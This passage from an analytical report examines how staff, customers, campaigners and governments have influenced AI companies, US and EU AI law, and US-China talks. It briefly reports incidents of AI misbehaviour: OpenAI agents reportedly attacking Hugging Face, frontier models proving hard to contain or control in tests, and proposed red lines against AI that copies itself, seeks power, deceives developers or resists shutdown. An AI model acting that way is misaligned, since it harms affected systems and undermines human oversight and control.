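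Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise probably had more effect on the other companies. It also didn't prevent Anthropic from withdrawing, in February 2026, its earlier pledge to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's executives argued that stopping alone made little sense while competitors carried on, which is how a player in the prisoner's dilemma would reason.

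### Project Maven

Google's own employees had won a more expensive concession in 2018. The company had a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

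No law, accident or competitor was pushing Google to leave, so the staff were very probably the cause. The contract was small for Google, though executives had hoped it would lead to more. That October Google also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said the work might conflict with its new principles, but also that it lacked some of the required security certificates.

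The Pentagon gave the Maven work to other companies, including Palantir. In February 2025, less than seven years after the employees' victory, Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a colleague explained the change by citing a global competition for AI that they believed democracies should lead.

### How the Pentagon punished Anthropic

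American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. These facts were undisputed in the lawsuit that followed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

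That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Dario Amodei defended them by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was treating Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

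Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

In early March the Pentagon formalized the designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two separate courts, which reached opposite results.

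In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The law at issue concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and the evidence showed that Anthropic could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. She also found that the government violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, the official who had written the case against it emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model.

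The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The 2018 law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, and the majority held that good intentions make no difference. The Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes each one through training. The majority also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was meant for deceit and subversion, and she warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

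For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

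Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. Yet its revenue kept growing fast. A smaller or slower-growing company might not have survived the same treatment.

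Thayer (2026) makes a serious argument for the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepting that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objecting to a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of a tool the armed forces depend on. Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a poor reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in its payroll department.

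In this dispute, the most powerful government in the world made restraint less attractive to AI companies, and did so publicly enough for every other developer to notice. Outsiders in the payoff tables above were trying to do this to racing instead. GPD's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) attributes the dispute to the lack of agreed limits on AI, which left one company to set its own limits and defend them.

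The American Civil Liberties Union, retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and technology trade associations filed briefs in Washington supporting Anthropic. In San Francisco, Lin cited briefs from trade associations and from 38 people who work on AI as evidence that the punishment would discourage others from speaking. The government had not contested that point, so the briefs probably made little difference to her decision.

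### Staff letters and resignations

While Anthropic was holding out, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse the same two uses. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon anyway.

Customers then had more effect than the letter. Many people deleted ChatGPT, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart. Within days Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI kept the contract, but it and the Pentagon added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. The customers' influence fits King's findings on boycotts, because media coverage was intense and users could switch quickly.

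At Google, the researcher Alex Turner tried to prevent a similar agreement. According to Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, senior managers insisted that the company would not give in, and then it quietly signed. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had signed a brief supporting Anthropic, but the deal still went ahead. In June, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director had resigned over the contracts.

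Google's staff had less leverage in 2026 than in 2018. Google had already abandoned its rule on weapons, a competitor had signed, and the consequences for a company that refused were well known.

In July, employees turned to the government instead. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Vice presidents at Google and Meta supported it, according to WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026). The signatories asked only for the capacity to slow AI development, though news reports often called the letter a demand to slow down. An employer could tolerate the actual request more easily because it required nothing from any company straight away.

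The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) described researchers at both companies who wanted more say over safety.

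In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio urged others to resign too. The case for leaving is that a company cannot easily replace its best people, and that someone who has left can speak more freely. The case for staying is that each departure removes someone who might have objected to the next decision. Amodei's account of recruitment suggests that researchers have the most influence before they join, when several companies are competing for them. So far, neither Coxon's nor Robinson's resignation has led to a publicly known change in how their former employers build or release models.

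### Executives who want to slow down

The leading executives now say much of what the signatories of 2023 said, as their support for Amodei's September plan showed.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their executives' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). American law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, because customers then tend to pay more for less. Executives who praise the same idea in public have not necessarily agreed on anything, so the subscribers will need evidence that the executives made promises to one another.

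Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to advise against joint plans, and it gives a company that does not really want to slow down a respectable excuse. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

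### What moved the companies?

The table places each result on the five-step scale and gives the most likely cause.

| Result | Highest step reached | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | 1. Attention | Outsiders, helped by the release of GPT-4 |
| White House and Seoul promises | 3. Procedure | Governments, and companies' wish to avoid stricter rules |
| Google leaves Maven, 2018 | 5. Costly change, later reversed | Staff |
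| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon, 2026 | 5. Heavy cost, but to keep an existing limit | The company's leaders |
| OpenAI amends its Pentagon contract, 2026 | 4. Binding rule, at little cost | Customers and bad publicity |
| Executives call for a slower pace, 2026 | 2. Words | Incidents and fear of their own models |
| Anthropic delays some research and training, 2026 | 5. Costly change, but small | The company's leaders |

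Outside campaigners did not clearly cause any of the changes that required companies to give something up. Employees caused one, which Google later undid. The timing of events in 2026 suggests that incidents matter more than petitions. Campaigners had asked companies for a slower pace since 2023 with little response, but the July letter and the executives' statements came soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Self-interest explains well the promises that required little of companies. It does not easily explain why Anthropic gave up Pentagon business, although the company gained customers and probably recruits by doing so.

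The table may understate outsiders' influence in one respect. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements over safety, and many researchers who sign letters came to the subject through academics and charities that had worked on it for years. If those outsiders had never organised, Anthropic's leaders might not have had any limits to defend. This influence is real but slow, and almost impossible to separate from the beliefs of the people who now run the companies.

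A clearer test may be coming. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer think their strongest internal models can be released safely. The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If either company withholds a finished model while a rival sells a similar one, it will have made the same sacrifice as the invented company Halcyon, though its own test results would be a more likely reason than anything campaigners did.

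## Have alliances changed AI law in the United States and the European Union?

Google and Anthropic withdrew limits they had set for themselves, but a company cannot change a law as easily. A US law could bind most frontier companies. The European Union has few frontier companies but about 450 million people, and a company that wants to sell them a model must follow EU rules wherever it built the model.

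Domestic law can also make an international agreement easier to reach. A government that already inspects its own laboratories has records it could show a rival, and legislators who have voted for limits at home have less reason to reject a treaty with the same limits.

### Three state bills

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so campaigners went to the states, above all California, where most of the leading companies have their headquarters. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action sponsored the bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported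 it. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several California Democrats in Congress opposed it.

Wiener weakened the bill that August, partly at Anthropic's request. He dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster happened. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He argued that the bill selected models by their size and cost, and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

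Newsom then asked a group of academics how to regulate frontier AI. One of them was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Their report of June 2025 recommended openness about safety practices, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener put all three into a new bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed that September.

New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The bill banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after the sponsors agreed to changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

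| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, 2024 | Enacted, 2025 | Enacted, 2025, after cuts |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent disasters, and be able to shut a model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None (Wiener removed them from a draft) | None |
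| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The two laws are binding rules, the fourth step on the scale used here, but they put little burden on the companies. Most large developers had already published safety frameworks. A company can now be fined for breaking its own framework, but a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

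Campaigners very probably brought about the laws, since no governor or company had proposed them and the same groups worked on one bill after another. The academics' influence is unusually easy to trace because their recommendations reappear in SB 53. But Newsom chose the academics after rejecting an earlier, stronger bill, and SB 53 left out the duties that companies had resisted most.

### The attempts to override the states

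In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, along with unions, child-safety groups, musicians and many Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican whose state protects singers from AI imitations, agreed to a five-year compromise and then abandoned it after protests from several of these groups. The next day, 1 July, the Senate removed the measure from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

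Republican leaders tried again that autumn, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, and failed again. The news site NOTUS attributes both defeats to bipartisan opposition. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept laws his administration thought too burdensome.

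The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has contested each of the administration's moves since then. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An act of Congress can override state law, but an executive order alone cannot. States can still lose in court on other grounds, and Colorado is already fighting over its AI law.

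In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill to Congress that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, a stronger duty than any in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Unions and consumer groups opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

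By early December 2026, Congress had still not overridden state AI laws. This is the clearest success of American alliances on AI, though a defensive one. Attorneys general, musicians and parents could reject a ban on state AI laws without agreeing on what those laws should say. The state laws also gave them something to bargain with, because companies that want a single national set of rules now have a reason to accept federal duties in exchange.

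### What voters want

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* tries to unite a similarly broad coalition behind its own demands. Besides the unions, churches and political groups already mentioned, its endorsers include Parents RISE!, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, Common Cause and Public Citizen. They want an off-switch in every powerful system and a ban on systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves without human control or resist shutdown. They also want independent reviewers to be able to block the development of a highly autonomous system unless it is obvious that people could control it.

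Most Americans share the coalition's unease. A CNN poll in September 2026 found that more than 75 per cent had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, and seven in ten opposed building data centres in their area, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly.

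Far fewer seem to have voted on AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide most people's votes in November, except in some local races and ballot measures. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, finds that it was rarely the main issue. Legislators can safely ignore an opinion that 80 per cent of voters hold if hardly any of them vote on it.

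Data centres are the exception, as voters opposed them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. Many people object because of electricity bills, noise or land, and have no view on superintelligence. But frontier AI depends on these buildings, and Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American capacity. If so, residents who never mention AI safety could slow the companies more than SB 53 does, unless the companies build elsewhere.

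### Election money

The industry had prepared for this election. Fortune (2026) dates the industry's serious interest in politics to the fight over SB 1047. Companies also lobby between elections. Meta, for example, reported spending more than $24 million in 2024 on federal lobbying about AI and many other subjects.

Most of the election money came through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums for or against candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national rulebook. Its main donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. By April, it and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million in donations (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant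 backing from Anthropic. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a related nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million himself (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). With this industry backing, Public First is hardly an alliance of outsiders, even when it supports the same laws as the unions and churches.

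AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to official filings compiled in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). About $50 million of that was meant to help Democrats. By late June, the pro-regulation side had spent nearly $28 million on the elections, compared with $22 million from the industry side.

The win totals that both networks announce mean little. White found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent money in 105 contests whose results were never in doubt and in only 44 competitive ones. Contested races are a better test. The figures below come from Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

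| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Industry side: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: $857,000 for his opponent | Moskowitz won |
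| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, a group of workers and activists: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |

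(White's own figure for South Carolina is lower, at nearly $4.1 million.)

Neither side can show that its money decided much. Democrats won both chambers in a national landslide, which is enough to explain why most of the Republicans in the table lost. The industry's most expensive victory, in a primary against an author of the RAISE Act, did not gain it an ally. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

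Leading the Future became more cautious as the public grew more hostile. Sledge calculates that AI super PACs put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races. In South Carolina, the winning Democrat attacked Graham over the industry's support, using the name "Data Center Darline". The threat of such spending may still have discouraged some legislators from proposing strict rules, an effect that election results would not show, but the threat will probably deter them less now.

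### The ban bill and the new Congress

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most ambitious bill so far, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would permanently ban any system that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved.

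Eight days earlier, Sanders had spoken at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation in Washington (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The bill's central demand is also in the declaration, so the coalition may well have influenced the bill. But Sanders was already one of the Senate's leading critics of the industry, and might have written a similar bill without the coalition. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also endorsed the bill (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

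The bill had no real chance in the Republican Congress and has only a slightly better one in the next. Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills when they take control in January 2027 (Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, 2026), but Trump can veto them. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. By Hashim's early count, Democrats could have up to 56 senators and 261 representatives, so even a united party would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, and Democrats are not united behind a ban. The bill's definition is also so broad that it may cover models already on sale, as the libertarian magazine Reason objected in November. The same article reported that Casar now prioritizes a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.

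A bargain is more likely. Trump wants to override state laws, and many Democrats want federal safety duties, so each has something to offer the other. Smith thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard along with tougher oversight. Congress can also use some of its powers without the president's signature. According to Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, Democrats will be able to investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees.

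### Europe's law and its delay

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, dealt with particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and set no specific duties for general-purpose models. More than 100 civil society organisations asked for stronger protection of people's rights and won much of it. The Act of 2024 bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools and the mass scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. It also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. Campaigners lost most of their fight against exceptions for police, border control and national security.

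Academics and the Future of Life Institute pressed for the EU's AI Act to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models, and in April 2023 more than 50 experts signed a paper against leaving these models out. The release of ChatGPT had helped their case by making a law without such models look out of date. France, Germany and Italy then tried to replace binding duties with self-regulation. Under the compromise, all developers of general-purpose models have to document them, but only developers of the most powerful ones have to assess and reduce serious risks.

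Scholars had more direct influence over the code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Independent experts, including Bengio, led the drafting in consultation with nearly 1,000 participants, and the Commission published the code in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to test their most powerful models for dangers such as loss of control and help with biological weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Renaissance Numérique warns that many civil society organisations lack the money and time to take part in such work, and that institutions may invite them mainly for show.

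The code is voluntary, but companies must still meet the legal duties behind it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. This gives the EU much more power over American companies than any state law gives California or New York.

Pressure to loosen the Act grew before most of it applied. In a 2024 report, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, blamed heavy regulation for part of Europe's weak growth. In February 2025 the American vice president, JD Vance, warned European leaders in Paris against excessive regulation of AI. That July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, which the Commission refused. In August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. In November the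 Commission proposed a delay after all, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, although more than 120 civil society groups and unions had objected to the plans.

The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. It postpones the duties for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission says the delay was needed because the technical standards for companies were late. They were late, but the Commission already knew that when it refused a pause in July 2025, so pressure from industry and Washington was probably decisive. Their effects are hard to separate because they asked for similar things in the same months.

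The delay does not cover the duties on general-purpose models. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. As with the ban on blinding lasers, the victims were easy to picture and no major industry depended on the product.

### The case against these campaigns

Opponents argue that the innovation lost to strict rules would outweigh the gain in safety. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) favours light rules aimed at core concerns and expects the threat of a veto to keep Congress within those limits. Fei-Fei Li objected to SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. Developers cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded, so she argued that the requirement might discourage companies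 from sharing models that universities and small firms rely on. Wiener responded by limiting the requirement to copies under the developer's control. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, and its main provisions apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Leading the Future's strategist, Zac Moffatt, told Fox News that the country needs a national framework. Campaigners object to removing state laws before Congress has passed something at least as strong, but few oppose a national law itself. Fifty different laws would be a burden, especially for small companies, though so far New York has largely copied California.

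Europe has produced few frontier AI companies, as its critics point out. The postponed duties cannot have directly caused this, because they have never applied. Expensive energy and a shortage of investors willing to risk billions are better explanations, though the prospect of strict rules may have put some founders off.

The fear of losing to China is a weak argument against laws like SB 53, because publishing a safety framework slows a company very little, and China itself makes companies register public chatbots with the government. It is a much stronger argument against the Sanders-Casar bill, because American companies would have to stop before China had agreed to anything, even though the bill would also commit the United States to seek a worldwide ban through agreements and export controls.

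## Have alliances brought the United States and China closer to an agreement?

American and European laws cannot stop a laboratory in Hangzhou from training a model, so limiting the AI race would require the American and Chinese governments to agree. By early December 2026, they had agreed only to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. Scientists and campaigners had spent three years asking for much more.

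### Where American and Chinese scientists meet

The closest equivalent of Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023 at an English country house. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell helped start them with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang was a former president of the technology company Baidu.

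At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines", things that no AI system should do, such as copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its developers. In Venice that September, they also called for national safety authorities to register models, report incidents to one another, and agree in advance on the warning signs that would trigger emergency plans. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for red lines that other countries could verify.

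The dialogues show that leading scientists in both countries can agree on the danger and what to do about it. Haas found that experts have the most influence when they agree. But the people who attend these meetings are usually worried already. Other prominent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, think the danger is exaggerated, and a government that prefers their view can cite them.

Two larger assessments are meant to cover a wider range of opinion. The first summit on AI safety, in 2023, led to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. About 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries, including China, have nominated advisers. The report reviews the evidence but does not recommend policies. The US government backed the first full edition, in January 2025, but not the second, in February 2026.

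The UN General Assembly created its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The following February, it approved the panel's 40 members, two of them American, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Haas's account of how experts gain influence starts with officials who want advice, but the Trump administration has kept its distance from both assessments and can get technical advice from American companies and its own testing centre instead.

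### How Chinese experts reach their leaders

China has no independent movement that could march or sue for limits on AI, so its experts depend on access to officials. Some hold official posts. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua who has taken part in the dialogues, chairs an expert committee on AI governance that the science ministry set up in 2019. Universities and academies also send confidential reports to the leadership, and if a senior leader writes a comment on a report, that can start work on a new policy.

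The Politburo, the small group at the top of the Communist Party, regularly invites professors to lecture it. In April 2025 it heard from Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University. At that session, Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor the risks of AI, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Experts also write technical standards, and in September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that mentioned the possibility of losing control of AI.

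The timing of these changes is consistent with scientists having influenced them. In July 2024, four months after the dialogue in Beijing, the party's Central Committee included oversight of AI safety in its plan for reform. But Chinese regulators had already issued rules in 2023, mainly to control what chatbots could say, so the government had its own reasons to want controllable AI.

It is also hard to tell scholars who shape policy from scholars who explain it. A commentary from Fudan University (2026), published ten days after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and adopts the Chinese government's description of the relationship. Its writers may have advised the government beforehand or simply endorsed its decisions afterward.

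### Seats at the summits

The summits have been the most public channel. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration about the risks of frontier AI. The United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025. A year later, in New Delhi, the United States and China both joined more than 90 countries in a declaration that dealt mostly with access to AI and created no duties.

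Campaign groups and academics had more opportunity to take part in the New Delhi AI summit than in earlier ones. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that India set up working groups, accredited events before the summit and put civil society sessions on the main programme. But the organisers did not let civil society in on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and chief executives attended. Hickok and colleagues found little connection between what the groups discussed and what governments decided. They call this a "participation paradox", in which civil society gets more invitations to speak but has almost no say over the agenda or the outcome. Nobody checks afterwards whether governments have kept their promises.

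Hickok and colleagues come from organisations that want a larger role for such groups and that ran their own event in New Delhi for more than 400 people. Their article does not compare drafts of the declaration, which would be the best way to find out whether campaigners changed it. Still, Renaissance Numérique also found that civil society has little influence on final decisions.

### What the appeals asked for

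Scientists and campaigners have also addressed governments directly. They made four main international appeals between September 2025 and October 2026.

| Appeal | Demand | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with ways to enforce it | More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, and more than 70 organisations |
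| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 100,000 people, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon |
| Moratorium call, September 2026 | A global moratorium on frontier AI | More than 60 civil society organisations and experts |
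| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | An international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents | About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Hinton |

The first appeal set a deadline of 31 December for governments to agree on red lines. Little time remains, and they have not begun to negotiate. The second drew signatures from people as far apart as Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Yao. The Chinese signatures make it harder to dismiss the statement as an attempt to slow down one side, but they are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept. The 2026 moratorium call, which the Business and Human Rights Centre publicised, is the most demanding and the furthest from anything a leading government has offered.

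The October letter is narrower. According to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026), the letter asks companies to accept independent oversight and to isolate models from outside networks while testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The signatories do not think voluntary promises are enough. They want the registry of incidents to be made public eventually.

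LeCun did not sign, because he blames the recent incidents on bad engineering and does not think they point to an existential danger. He objects more to the scientists' wider fears than to their proposal, since better containment would also guard against bad engineering. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, replied that the AI Act already deals with the risk. But the Act covers models that companies offer in Europe and may not apply to one that a company is still testing in California.

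### The talks began before the alarm

Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in mid-May 2026. China announced the dialogue as a result of the summit but gave no date for it. The US government had issued no similar statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* appeared. At first, the only American confirmation came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A Chinese spokesman then supported his remarks, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

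The agreement came before the summer's main incident and before the appeals of 2026, so neither can explain it. The 2025 appeals could have contributed, but newer and more specific fears explain it better. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank that supported the talks, pointed out that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Chinese models were likely to catch up soon. Bessent had warned that criminals could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale, and as treasury secretary he had reason to protect banks without a public campaign.

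The two governments were also already bargaining over trade. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes how, by the time of the summit, the United States had eased its controls on some AI chips and China had suspended its controls on rare earths until November. A dialogue was easy to add because it committed both governments only to talking.

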